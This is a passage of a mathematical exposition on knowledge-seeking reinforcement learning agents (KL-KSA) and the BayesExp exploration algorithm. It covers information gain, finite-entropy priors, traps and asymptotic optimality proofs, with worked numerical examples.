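- Prediction error measures how badly a prediction fitted the percept that followed, and it stays high for a coin that the agent already knows to be fair, whereas information gain is then zero.
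- Learning progress, which Schmidhuber's curious agents seek, is the amount by which a predictor's error on its data falls when the predictor learns, whereas information gain counts every shift in belief, including one that makes the next prediction worse.
- Success at prediction, the goal of the prediction-seeking agent, is highest in a world without surprises, where information gain is zero.

### What counts as noise depends on the model class

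The subtraction works only because the agent's class already separates randomness inside an environment from ignorance about which environment is true, and the same predictions can be consistent with more than one way of drawing that line. Take a sealed box with a ball in it that is either black or white, and consider three agents:

- Alice's class contains a world with a black ball and a world with a white ball, at 1/2 each. Opening the box is worth 1 bit.
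- Bob's class contains a single world, in which the colour is settled at random when the box opens. Opening it is worth 0 bits.
- Carol's class contains all three of these worlds, at 1/3 each. Opening the box is worth 2/3 of a bit.

All three agents predict black with probability 1/2 and agree about everything that could happen afterwards, so no experiment could show that one predicts better than the others. The Shannon agent uses only the mixture, so it would value the box at 1 bit in each case, but the value KL-KSA assigns to the box depends on how its designer divided the possibilities into environments.

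This weakens the claim that knowledge is a more objective goal than reward. An agent whose class contains all computable environments is in Carol's position, because the world that picks a colour at random is also computable, so it will treat some of its ignorance as noise. The effect is small if the agent gives the random world much less weight than the worlds in which the colour is fixed.

### Plans of several steps

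To judge a plan, KL-KSA applies the same formula to whole sequences of percepts. Let $\vec e$ be the next $m$ percepts, with the policy $\pi$ choosing the actions between them. The definition, which Leike and Hutter restate from the 2013 paper, is in the present notation

$$V^{\pi}_{I}(h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\sum_{\vec e}\nu(\vec e\mid h)\log_2\frac{\nu(\vec e\mid h)}{\xi(\vec e\mid h)}$$

KL-KSA follows the policy with the highest $V_I$. Both identities hold for sequences of percepts as well as single percepts, so the value of a policy is the entropy of everything the agent might see minus the entropy due to noise.

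Looking several steps ahead can reveal value that no single step has. Suppose that two environments, again at 1/2 each, differ only in a secret one-bit message. The agent can read the key and an enciphered copy of the message. The key is set by a fair coin flip. If it is 0, the copy matches the message, and if it is 1, the copy shows the opposite. On its own, each of the two bits is a fair coin flip in both environments, so an agent that looks one step ahead values each at 0 bits and has no reason to read either. An agent that looks two steps ahead values reading both at 1 bit, because together they reveal the message. KL-KSA will therefore read a random bit if it helps to interpret something else.

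Sun and colleagues proved that the expected gain of a plan is the sum of the expected gains of its steps. The key contributes 0 bits, and the copy contributes 1 once the agent has the key. The proof uses two facts. First, the logarithm of the total change in an environment's weight is the sum of the logarithms of the changes at each step. Second, before a percept arrives, the average of the agent's possible new beliefs equals its present belief, so the agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in any particular direction.

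Because expected gains add up, the agent can plan as a reward seeker does. It works backwards from the last step and values each action at its immediate expected gain plus the expected value of the situation it leads to. The total is also the knowledge the agent expects to have gained by the end of the plan, so the agent avoids the Square agent's conflict between summing over steps and counting at a final date.

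The gains add up only in expectation. If the agent tests twice and sees a 1 and then a 0, its weights go from 1/2 to 0.9 and back to 1/2. The two gains are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, which sum to 1.268, but the total gain is 0 because the agent's final beliefs are the same as its initial ones. Sun and colleagues found the same gap in a simulation with 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes. The sum of the individual gains rose steadily, while the divergence of the current beliefs from the prior went up and down.

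### A slot machine with unknown odds

Observations usually contain both noise and evidence, as when an agent learns the odds of a slot machine. An arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $\theta$ and otherwise gives 0. At first the agent considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ pulls, its belief is a Beta distribution over $\theta$ that narrows as $n$ grows. The distribution has mean $p=(s+1)/(n+2)$ and variance $p(1-p)/(n+3)$.

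The number of possible environments is now uncountable, so integrals replace the sums, but the identities still hold. The expected information from one more pull is the average divergence of a coin with bias $\theta$ from a coin with bias $p$. For small differences that divergence is about $(\theta-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$ in natural-log units (one such unit is 1.44 bits). The average of $(\theta-p)^2$ is the variance, so $p$ cancels and leaves

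$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]\approx\frac{1}{2(n+3)}\ \text{natural units}\approx\frac{0.72}{n+3}\ \text{bits}$$

Sun and colleagues give an exact formula. For an arm that has succeeded in exactly half of its pulls, it yields these values:

| Pulls so far | Entropy of the next reward | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.279 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
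| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.00072 bits |

The Shannon agent values the thousandth pull as much as the first, whereas KL-KSA values each pull roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pulls before it. Sun and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected information gain, which in this example is $1/(2(n+2))$ nats for any record of successes and failures. If every pull has succeeded, the gain is a little smaller, about $0.42/n$ nats ($0.61/n$ bits) when $n$ is large, so it still shrinks at the same rate.

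With several arms, KL-KSA mostly pulls the one it has tried least, so it keeps measuring the odds of bad arms as carefully as those of good ones. A reward seeker would settle on the best arm once it was reasonably sure which one that was.

Each doubling of the number of pulls adds about half a bit, so the total gain grows logarithmically and has no upper limit. An agent that pulled one arm forever could expect to gain infinitely many bits about the single number $\theta$, because specifying it exactly would take infinitely many digits.

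### Why the prior needs finite entropy

An agent that looks ahead without limit has no basis for choosing between two plans that are both expected to yield infinitely many bits of information, even if it would learn everything much more slowly under one of them.

For a countable class, every plan has a finite value if the prior has finite entropy. The expected gain of any plan equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Entropy can't fall below zero, so no plan's expected gain can exceed the entropy of the prior, however long the plan is. In the example with flips and tests, that limit was 1 bit.

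If the prior has infinite entropy, the limit disappears. The expected entropy of the agent's beliefs is still infinite after any finite number of steps, so the fall in entropy is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The definition by KL divergence still works over a finite horizon, because one of $N$ possible percepts can't yield more than $\log_2 N$ bits on average. Discounting helps for the same reason, but Sun and colleagues show that even geometric discounting can fail if the number of possible outcomes may grow over time. In their example, slot machines with more and more outcomes become available so quickly that the discounted total information gain is infinite. They conclude that the total information in the environment, or the speed at which it grows, must have a limit.

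AIXI's usual prior, which weights each environment by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, has infinite entropy. Leuenberger (2025), in *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, a post to a mailing list on algorithmic information theory, cites the fact from an exercise in the standard textbook by Li and Vitányi. A family of very simple worlds is enough to prove it. In world $n$, a lamp comes on at step $n$ and nothing else ever happens. A program for this world has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for the digits and at most about $2\log_2\log_2 n$ more to mark where they end. Up to a constant factor, the world's weight is therefore at least

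$$\frac{1}{n(\log_2 n)^2}$$

We can group the worlds by the number of binary digits in $n$. There are about $2^k$ worlds with $k$ digits, each with a weight of about $2^{-k}/k^2$, so the group has a total weight of about $1/k^2$. Learning that one of these worlds is the true one gives about $k$ bits of information. The group so contributes about $k\times 1/k^2=1/k$ to the entropy, and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit. Some values of $n$ have shorter programs than this estimate assumes, but their greater weight only makes the sum larger.

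An agent in this family learns which world it is in just by waiting. The lamp comes on at some definite step, and the agent then has a finite amount of information, but the expected amount is infinite because very late steps are just probable enough to keep the average growing without limit. In a reply to Leuenberger, Aram Ebtekar argued that expected values matter only where the law of large numbers applies, and suggested looking at the probability of high complexity instead. Following this suggestion would require redefining KL-KSA, because it maximizes an expected value.

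A slightly steeper prior solves the problem. Let the weights be proportional to

$$2^{-(1+\delta)K(\nu)}$$

for some small positive $\delta$, such as 0.1. Apart from the effects of rescaling the weights to add up to 1, each environment then contributes $1.1\,K(\nu)\,2^{-1.1K(\nu)}$ to the entropy. This is $2^{-K(\nu)}$ multiplied by $1.1\,K(\nu)\,2^{-0.1K(\nu)}$, a factor that never exceeds 6. The numbers $2^{-K(\nu)}$ add up to at most 1 over the whole class, so the entropy is finite. A gentler change also works, which is to divide each weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ by $K(\nu)$.

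The steeper prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so the agent does not rule out any world it could have discovered before, but it starts out more sceptical of complicated ones. With $\delta=0.1$, an environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts out 2,048 times less probable instead of 1,024 times. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the agent needs about 100 more bits of evidence than under the original prior to become equally confident in it.

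## What an information-gain agent learns

A prior with finite entropy limits how much KL-KSA can expect to learn in total. The proof of the agent's main theorem starts from this limit. Because the agent always follows the most informative plan, it eventually has little left to learn from any plan.

### The theorem

Orseau et al. proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. For example, it may learn from other evidence to predict what pressing a certain button would do, without ever pressing it.

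The result is easiest to state for an agent that plans in stages. It has a fixed series of planning dates $t_1<t_2<\dots$. At each date it picks the plan with the highest expected information gain by the next date, and then carries that plan out. The conditions are:

- The true environment $\mu$ belongs to the countable class $\mathcal{M}$ and has a positive prior weight.
- The prior has finite entropy.
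- There are finitely many actions and percepts, so each stage has a best plan.

Let $D_i^\pi$ be the KL divergence of $\mu$'s probabilities from the mixture's, for the percepts that would arrive during stage $i$ if the policy $\pi$ chose the actions. Both sets of probabilities take the history up to $t_i$ as given. Then, with probability 1,

$$\max_\pi D_i^\pi \to 0$$

The maximum covers every possible plan for the stage, including plans the agent would never choose.

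As Leike and Hutter point out, an ordinary Bayesian agent has no such guarantee, even with Solomonoff's prior. It is guaranteed to learn to predict well only on the history its own actions produce. The mixture's probability for a history is never less than $w(\mu)$ times the true probability, so the expected divergences of all its next-percept predictions add up to at most $\log_2 1/w(\mu)$. If $\mu$ has prior weight 1/1024, the total is at most 10 bits over the agent's whole life, whatever policy it follows.

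This bound does not apply to actions the agent does not take. The reward seeker that tried the risky action at step 100, failed, and played safe from then on correctly predicts every reward it receives. But if the risky action starts to give a reward at step 500, the agent at step 1,000 would still give that reward less than a 1 percent chance, even though it is certain.

In Leike's account, an agent learns on-policy when it learns the value of the policy it is following, and off-policy when it learns the value of a different one. KL-KSA learns to predict off-policy, for all policies at once.

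### A finite budget of information

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) also uses the main steps of this proof, but for Inq, a reward-seeking agent that explores for information. The argument is simpler for KL-KSA because that agent only gathers information.

Let $V_i^*$ be the expected information gain of the best plan at date $t_i$. The agent carries out this plan, so $V_i^*$ is also the amount it expects to collect during the stage. Expected gains add up along a history, and their total can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so the stages share one budget:

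$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_\xi[V_i^*] \le \mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

With 1,024 equally probable environments, the agent can expect to gain at most 10 bits of information in total. It can therefore expect at most 100 planning times at which the best plan has an expected information gain of 0.1 bits or more.

That is an average over all the environments, in which the expected sum in the true environment $\mu$ has weight $w(\mu)$. No environment contributes a negative amount, so the expected sum in $\mu$ is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/w(\mu)$. In the example, this allows up to 102,400 dates with a plan worth 0.1 bits. Since the terms are non-negative and their expected sum is finite, the sum is finite with probability 1 and its terms go to zero. So $V_i^*\to 0$ in $\mu$.

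The bound is too large to be a useful guide to how long learning takes. Under the steeper prior with $\delta=0.1$, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of at least $2^{-110}$, so the bound on the sum is about $10^{33}$ times the entropy of the prior. The corresponding bound on errors along the agent's own path is 110 bits.

### From no information to correct predictions

It remains to show that the agent predicts correctly once no plan promises much information. The expected gain of any plan is the average divergence of the environments' predictions from the mixture's, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The true environment is one term of that average, and the other terms can't be negative. For every policy $\pi$, therefore,

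$$w(\mu\mid h_{<t_i})\,D_i^\pi \;\le\; V_i^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_i^\pi \;\le\; \frac{V_i^*}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t_i})}$$

The proof depends on the agent following the most informative plan. A reward seeker's plan also stops being informative in the long run, because the same limit on total information applies. But that plan is not the most informative one available, so its lack of further information gain does not limit what other plans could still reveal.

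The last inequality is useful only if the weight in the denominator does not shrink to zero along with $V_i^*$. It can't in a deterministic class, because the true environment's predictions are never wrong, but in a noisy class an unlucky run of percepts can lower the true environment's weight. Cohen and colleagues use the inverse of this weight, $z_t = 1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$, to prove that the weight still stays above some positive number with probability 1.

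The example with flips and tests shows why this works. Suppose that the first of its two environments is true. Its weight starts at 1/2, so $z$ starts at 2. With probability 0.9 the test returns 1, the true environment's weight rises to 0.9, and $z$ falls to 1.11. With probability 0.1 the test returns 0, the weight falls to 0.1, and $z$ jumps to 10. The average is

$$0.9\times 1.11 + 0.1\times 10 = 2$$

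which is where $z$ started. This is no accident. Bayes' rule multiplies $z$ by $\xi(e)/\mu(e)$ when the percept $e$ arrives, and $e$ arrives with probability $\mu(e)$. The average factor is therefore the sum of $\xi(e)$ over the percepts that $\mu$ allows, which is at most 1.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so $z$ can't grow without bound, and the weight of $\mu$ can't approach zero. The chance that such a martingale ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. So the chance that the true environment's weight ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1 percent.

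Because the weight is bounded away from zero and $V_i^*$ goes to zero, $D_i^\pi$ goes to zero for every plan at once, which completes the proof. A small divergence also means the probabilities are close. Suppose the best plan is worth 0.001 bits and the true environment has weight 1/2. Then $D_i^\pi$ is at most 0.002 bits for every plan, and by Pinsker's inequality the mixture's probability for any event during the stage is within 2.7 percentage points of the true one.

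### How the horizon matters

The theorem covers only what can happen between one planning date and the next. If no stage is longer than ten steps, the agent may never learn anything that takes eleven steps to uncover. Stages of growing length, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, remove this limit because a plan of any fixed length eventually fits into a stage. The proof still works because the budget does not depend on stage length.

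Growing horizons are harder for agents that explore only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues warn that predictions can become accurate for every fixed number of steps ahead and still be poor over a horizon that keeps growing. Suppose the error at step $t$ in predicting the next $k$ steps were $k/(t+k)$. For the next ten steps, the error would be about 0.01 at step 1,000 and would keep falling. But if the agent's horizon were always as long as its past, the error would stay at 1/2. KL-KSA avoids this problem because it carries out each stage's best plan in full, so the budget limits its error over the whole stage.

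The proof fails if the horizon moves forward every time the agent acts, as it did for the agent that never opened the box. The budget limits only the information the agent gathers, so $V^*$ can stay at 1 bit indefinitely.

Having no final date causes a different problem. There may be no best plan, even if the prior has finite entropy and every plan therefore has finite value. For example, suppose an instrument works only once and becomes a little more accurate with each step the agent waits. Using it one step later is always better, but waiting forever is worth nothing. Leike and Hutter avoid such cases by giving the agent a finite lifetime, which may depend on the current step.

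### What stays unknown

An agent can predict the outcome of every plan without knowing which environment is true. If two environments give the same probabilities whatever the agent does, no percept can change the ratio of their weights. Carol, for example, gave equal weights to a black ball, a white ball and a ball of random colour in the sealed box. If she opens the box and sees black, her weights become 2/3 for the ball that was always black and 1/3 for the random one. These weights never change, because the two environments agree about everything that could happen next. If the random environment is the true one, she will always think it the less likely of the two, although all her predictions are perfect.

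The prior therefore permanently affects what the agent believes about such pairs, but not how well the agent predicts in the long run.

The agent also can't test what its own actions have made untestable. Suppose there are two possible tests for a rock sample, and each destroys it. One would reveal 1 bit about the rock's composition and the other 2 bits about its age, so KL-KSA chooses the second. If nothing else gives evidence about the composition, the agent's beliefs about it stay at 1/2 and 1/2 forever. The theorem still holds, since no available plan has a result that depends on the composition. Under the theorem, the agent learns to predict the results of actions it could still take but doesn't, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently in the past.

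### Traps

An agent in a trap where every action brings the same observation also satisfies the theorem, because it can predict the results of everything it could do. Orseau brought up this case in the interview with Muehlhauser. An agent whose goal was to predict all its possible futures could achieve it by jumping into such a trap. KL-KSA has no reason to do so, because its goal is to gain information along the way, and it would gain none from a trap it already understands.

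Whether the agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps depends on what it knows, although Orseau et al. state this avoidance as a general result. If every environment the agent still considers possible predicts the same constant observation behind a door, going through that door is worth 0 bits, and any action it expects to learn from is worth more. But a region the agent can't leave may also be full of information, like a library whose door locks behind the visitor. KL-KSA will enter the library if it expects to learn more there by the next planning date than it could outside.

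A trap that the agent only suspects is itself something to learn about. Let the agent stand in a hall with a door and a room:

- The door leads to a trap with probability 0.8. Otherwise the agent sees a light and is back in the hall at the next step. Going through reveals which case is true, and this is worth 0.722 bits.
- The room holds the result of one test like those above. Reading it is worth 0.531 bits the first time and nothing after that.

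The two facts are independent, and each visit takes one step. If the agent tries the door first, it has only a 0.2 chance of being able to visit the room afterwards, so it can expect $0.722+0.2\times0.531$ bits from the two steps together.

| Order of visits | Expected gain after one step | Expected gain after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Door, then room | 0.722 bits | 0.828 bits |
| Room, then door | 0.531 bits | 1.253 bits |

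An agent with one step left before its next planning date goes straight through the door, while an agent with two steps left visits the room first. The trap deprives the agent only of the information it could otherwise have gathered before that date, so it leaves the dangerous door until last.

The agent still goes through the door eventually, because after the room it has nothing else to learn and the door offers 0.722 bits. A longer horizon only delays the risk, and a horizon that is too short makes the agent take it sooner. With ten such rooms and a five-step stage, the best plan is to visit four rooms and use the last step on the door, because the door yields more information than a fifth room. The agent then has an 80 percent chance of never seeing the other six rooms. With an eleven-step stage, it would have visited all ten rooms before trying the door.

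If the door had a window, the agent could learn the same 0.722 bits by looking in, without going through. If it saw a trap, it would assign no further value to going through the door.

The agent also doesn't leave a risky door until last if most of what it could learn lies behind it. If it assigns a 1 percent chance to a trap and a 99 percent chance to a way through to 10 bits of new information, it goes through, and sometimes it is caught. No rule for choosing actions could rule this out, because two worlds can look the same from the hall when one has the trap behind the left door and the other has it behind the right. An agent can't tell which world it is in, so it risks being caught if it goes through either door without further evidence.

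### Several sources of information

In the Muehlhauser interview, Orseau also predicted that the agent would not stay too long with one source of information and might sometimes explore elsewhere before returning, so it would not be "a monomaniac agent". Orseau hedged this prediction with "I think" and "it seems", and offered no proof.

The prediction is right for slot machines with unknown odds, because the agent soon has more to learn from a neglected machine and so alternates between machines.

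It fails as a general rule. Suppose one archive reveals 1 bit per step for 1,000 steps, another reveals half a bit per step for the same number of steps, and the agent can move freely between them. If the next planning date is 1,000 steps away, the agent reads all of the first archive before starting the second, because the first stays equally informative until it runs out.

The theorem does imply a weaker form of what Orseau expected. The agent can't forever ignore a source that would yield at least some fixed amount of information, say 0.01 bits, before the next planning date. If such a source were available at infinitely many dates, $V_i^*$ would be at least 0.01 at each of them and so could not go to zero.

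### When nothing is left to learn

If all the environments that the agent still considers possible assign the same probabilities to every future percept, every plan is worth 0 bits and all actions tie. What KL-KSA does then depends on the tie-breaking rule its designer chose. It might stand still, move at random, or repeat its last action forever. Unlike a reward seeker, which can start using what it has learned to get reward, KL-KSA has no further use for its knowledge. It also loses its reason to avoid known traps, since being trapped no longer reduces what it can learn.

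This can happen in a small deterministic class, where a few observations may leave nothing more to learn. In a noisy class, the information left to gain may shrink without ever reaching zero, as in the example with flips and tests.

If the class contains all computable environments, the agent never runs out of information to gain. For any history and next action, some environments in the class fit the history but disagree about the next percept, so every action has a positive expected gain. KL-KSA only compares plans with one another, so if the best plan offers a billionth of a bit, the agent will pursue it just as it would pursue a whole bit.

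## BayesExp: bursts of exploration above a threshold

BayesExp combines KL-KSA, which never uses its knowledge to gain reward, with AIXI, which may stop exploring too soon. When BayesExp could learn a lot, it acts as KL-KSA for a while. Otherwise it seeks reward as AIXI does. Lattimore introduced the agent in the 2013 thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, and Leike restates its algorithm and main theorem.

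In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter described a simpler forerunner of BayesExp, an agent that is weakly optimal in deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. It acts as if the true environment were the first one on its list that fits the history. At each step $t$, it also starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions with probability $1/t$. They expected that adding similar exploration to AIXI would make it weakly optimal. BayesExp also covers noisy environments, and it calculates when and how to explore instead of choosing both at random.

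### The algorithm

The designer chooses a sequence of positive thresholds $\varepsilon_1\ge\varepsilon_2\ge\dots$ that falls to zero. At step $t$ the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It works out its effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.
2. It finds the most informative plan for that many steps and the plan's expected information gain, $V^*_I$.
3. If $V^*_I>\varepsilon_t$, it follows this plan for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. This is a burst of exploration.
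4. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy that maximizes expected reward under the mixture.
5. It returns to line 1 with the longer history.

The threshold sets both the expected information gain needed to start a burst and the fraction of the remaining discount weight that the horizon may leave out. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a threshold of 0.1, the agent starts a 22-step burst when it can expect to gain more than 0.1 bits. Once the threshold has fallen to 0.01, it starts a 44-step burst when it can expect more than 0.01 bits. As the agent ages, it therefore explores for smaller amounts of information and for longer at a time.

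Leike and Hutter later changed the policies to make the agent easier to compute. Their agent uses a reward-seeking policy within $2^{-t}$ of the best and an information-seeking policy within $\varepsilon_t/2$ of the best. The test in line 3 and the length of the bursts stay the same.

The example of the safe and the risky action shows how BayesExp avoids AIXI's mistake. After the risky action has failed at step 100, the worlds in which it will ever succeed have a combined probability of 1/103. As time passes, the action would already succeed in more and more of these worlds, so the value of another test rises toward 0.079 bits. The threshold eventually falls below the value of a test, and the agent tries the action again. If this test also fails, the next one is worth less, but the threshold keeps falling, so there is always another burst. An agent in the world where the action starts to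 succeed at step 500 will therefore discover this and then receive a reward of 1 instead of 1/2.

### Why a burst must run its full length

An agent can learn some facts only by exploring for many steps in a row. Suppose waiting at the entrance to a corridor gives a reward of 0.05 at every step. Walking down the corridor gives 0 for 21 steps, and any other action takes the agent back to the entrance. In one world the corridor is a dead end, and in the other it leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.9$, walking is worth $0.9^{21}\approx0.109$ in the second world, about twice as much as waiting.

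An agent that turns back after 20 steps receives 20 zeros in either world, so a hundred such attempts would teach it nothing more. A burst of 22 steps, the effective horizon for a threshold of 0.1, lets the agent determine which world it is in.

Leike uses an example of this kind, in which the corridor may open at any time, to show that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore for a full effective horizon infinitely often. It does not need to explore for longer, because everything beyond the horizon can change the value by at most $\varepsilon_t$.

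Random exploration rarely gets through such a corridor. If the agent flipped a fair coin between two actions at each step, it would take 21 correct steps in a row about once in two million attempts. The forerunner relies on such chance runs, which are enough for an asymptotic theorem. BayesExp plans the whole burst of exploration in advance, so it walks straight down the corridor.

The agent also has to keep to its plan. If it replanned at every step with a horizon that moved forward, it could keep postponing the informative part, like the agent that never opened the box. The proof of the theorem also depends on this commitment, because it requires the agent to collect, on average, the information it started the burst to get.

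### The theorem and its condition

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any countable class of environments if $H_t(\varepsilon)$ never shrinks as $t$ grows and

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t}\to 0$$

A burst lasts $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps and yields more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits on average, so the agent explores for fewer than $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ steps per expected bit. The condition requires this bound to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

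With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$, the threshold at step one million is 0.001 bits and a burst lasts 66 steps. Exploring at this threshold therefore takes 66,000 steps per bit, or 6.6 percent of the steps so far. At step one trillion, it takes 132 million steps per bit, but this is 0.013 percent of the steps so far. The threshold $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ would fall too fast, because the ratio of steps per bit to steps so far would equal the length of a burst, which keeps growing.

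A suitable sequence of thresholds exists whenever the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. This is true of geometric discounting, where the horizon is constant for a fixed $\varepsilon$, and of some other discount functions, such as $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, where the horizon grows roughly as $\sqrt t$.

It fails for $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. The remaining weight at step $t$ is then $1/t$, and half of it lies more than $t$ steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal across all deterministic computable environments with this discount function. A reward may become available only after the agent explores from some step $t$ to step $2t$. If the agent makes such runs infinitely often, each one fills half of the steps it has taken so far, and its average shortfall can't vanish in an environment where exploring reduces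 reward. If it stops making them, it misses the reward in an environment where a later run would have made it available.

### Counting the bursts

The main step in the proof is to show that the fraction of time spent in bursts tends to zero. This step uses the fact that, when the prior has finite entropy, the agent can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total. The same limit applies to KL-KSA.

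Begin with a fixed threshold of 0.1 bits, bursts of 50 steps (which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.955) and a prior entropy of 20 bits. Each burst has an expected information gain of more than 0.1 bits when it starts. The steps between bursts can't have a negative expected gain, so the bursts together can't exceed 20 bits. According to the mixture, the expected number of bursts is therefore at most

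$$\frac{20}{0.1}=200$$

which is 10,000 steps over the agent's entire life. With the approximately optimal policies of Leike and Hutter, a burst might yield only half as much, so the limit would be 400 bursts.

As with KL-KSA, the bound in the true environment $\mu$ is larger by a factor of $1/w(\mu)$. If $\mu$ has a prior probability of 1/1024, the bound is 204,800 bursts, or about 10.2 million steps. Exploration then takes up at most about 1 percent of the first billion steps, and this maximum percentage keeps falling as the number of steps grows.

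When the threshold falls, the total number of bursts may be infinite, but the same accounting limits how often they occur. Add up the expected gains that the agent calculates at the start of each burst. The expected value of this sum in $\mu$ is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/w(\mu)$, so with probability 1 the sum is some finite number $S$. Every burst up to step $n$ contributes more than $\varepsilon_n$ to $S$, because earlier thresholds were at least as high. There are thus at most $S/\varepsilon_n$ such bursts, and none is longer than $H_n(\varepsilon_n)$. The share of the first $n$ steps that the agent spends in bursts is at most

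$$S\cdot\frac{H_n(\varepsilon_n)}{n\,\varepsilon_n}$$

and the theorem's condition makes this go to zero.

### Value between bursts

Rare exploration is useful only if the agent does well the rest of the time. The agent takes a reward-seeking step only when no plan over the horizon has an expected information gain above $\varepsilon_t$ bits (line 3). By the argument used for KL-KSA, the mixture's predictions for all these plans therefore become accurate as the threshold falls.

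An agent that predicts accurately for every plan will choose a good one. If it misjudges the value of each plan by at most $\delta$, it can overrate the plan it chooses by $\delta$ and underrate the best plan by $\delta$, so it loses at most $2\delta$. With a threshold of 0.001 bits and a weight of 1/2 on the true environment, Pinsker's inequality again limits the error within the horizon to 0.027. Rewards beyond the horizon add at most 0.001 to the error, so $\delta$ is at most 0.028 and the loss is less than 0.06.

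This figure applies to the reward-seeking policy, but BayesExp may soon interrupt that policy with a burst. The value at a given step includes later rewards, so it begins to fall before the burst starts. In a deterministic world, including the steps within one horizon before each burst at most doubles the number of affected steps, and their share still goes to zero. In a noisy world, a burst may be likely soon but not occur, so the proof also has to show that this doesn't happen often. The shortfall, averaged over time, then goes to zero.

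### Why the threshold must fall, but slowly

With a fixed threshold, the agent makes finitely many bursts and then stops exploring, even if it could still learn more. In the example of the risky action, after the failure at step 100, every plan of 50 steps or fewer has an expected information gain below 0.08 bits. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 bits would therefore play safe forever after that failure, as AIXI does, and miss the reward that starts at step 500. When the agent thinks the true world is improbable, the expected information gain can be small even if the agent loses a lot of reward by not exploring.

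A fixed threshold also fixes the length of the bursts under geometric discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a threshold of 0.1, the agent would never reach the end of a 30-step corridor.

A threshold that falls faster lets the agent learn more but puts a weaker bound on the time it spends exploring. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the same prior as before, the threshold $1/\log_2 t$ is still 0.033 bits at step one billion, and the agent can expect to have spent at most 2 percent of its time in bursts. With $1/\sqrt t$, the threshold is about a thousand times lower by then, so the agent learns far more of what it could. But the bound on its exploration is 64 billion steps, which doesn't restrict the first billion at all. Both sequences satisfy the theorem, which concerns only the limit.

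### A version with a finite bound

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) uses the name BayesExp for a different algorithm with an explicit limit on mistakes. This algorithm requires geometric discounting and a finite class of $K$ environments that are equally probable at the start.

This agent measures disagreement between predictions instead of information gain. It considers only the policy that is optimal for the mixture and the policies that are optimal in some environment that is still plausible. For each policy, it computes the total variation distance between each plausible environment's predictions for the next $d$ steps and the mixture's, where $d$ is an effective horizon. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. If the largest distance exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent follows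 the corresponding policy for exactly $d$ steps.

The agent also keeps a running total of each environment's squared distance from the mixture, and discards an environment when its total passes a set limit. Every burst adds at least the square of the threshold to some remaining environment's total, so the number of bursts is finite. Like the earlier proof, this one works by counting, but it uses a limit on each environment's total disagreement with the mixture instead of a single limit on information.

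For ten environments, $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerated shortfall of 5 percent of the maximum value, their theorem limits the agent to roughly 700 million bad steps with at least 90 percent probability. The constants are loose, and the agent can do much better when the environments are easy to tell apart. But Lattimore and Hutter also proved that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the general form of the bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

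Restricting exploration to possibly optimal policies avoids a waste in the 2013 design. Suppose an archive contains thousands of bits that have no bearing on reward. The 2013 agent gives up reward to read it whenever the expected information gain from a burst there exceeds the threshold. The 2014 agent has no reason to go there if no plausible environment makes the visit part of an optimal policy. However, its guarantee does not cover the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter left countable classes to future work, though they were optimistic about extending the algorithm to them.

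### Why the optimality is only weak

In the world where the risky action never gives a reward, the 2013 agent keeps returning to it. The most informative plan is to try the action at every step of the burst, since each attempt tests a slightly different set of worlds. When the threshold is 0.01 and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent receives 44 rewards of zero in a row. Less than 1 percent of the discount weight lies after those steps, so the agent's value at the start of the burst is below 0.005, compared with 0.5 for playing safe.

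Later bursts are rarer, but each loses at least as much value as earlier ones. At a threshold of 0.001, a burst takes up 99.9 percent of the discount weight, and the value at its start is at most 0.0005. The gaps between bursts grow, so the average shortfall goes to zero, but the shortfall itself returns to almost 1/2 infinitely often. Strong optimality requires the shortfall to eventually stay near zero.

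Changing the sequence of thresholds would not make BayesExp strongly optimal in all computable environments, because no deterministic policy is, and BayesExp is deterministic once its designer has fixed a rule for ties. In some smaller classes of environments the bursts eventually end, for instance when a few observations identify a deterministic environment, and the agent then loses no more reward to exploration.

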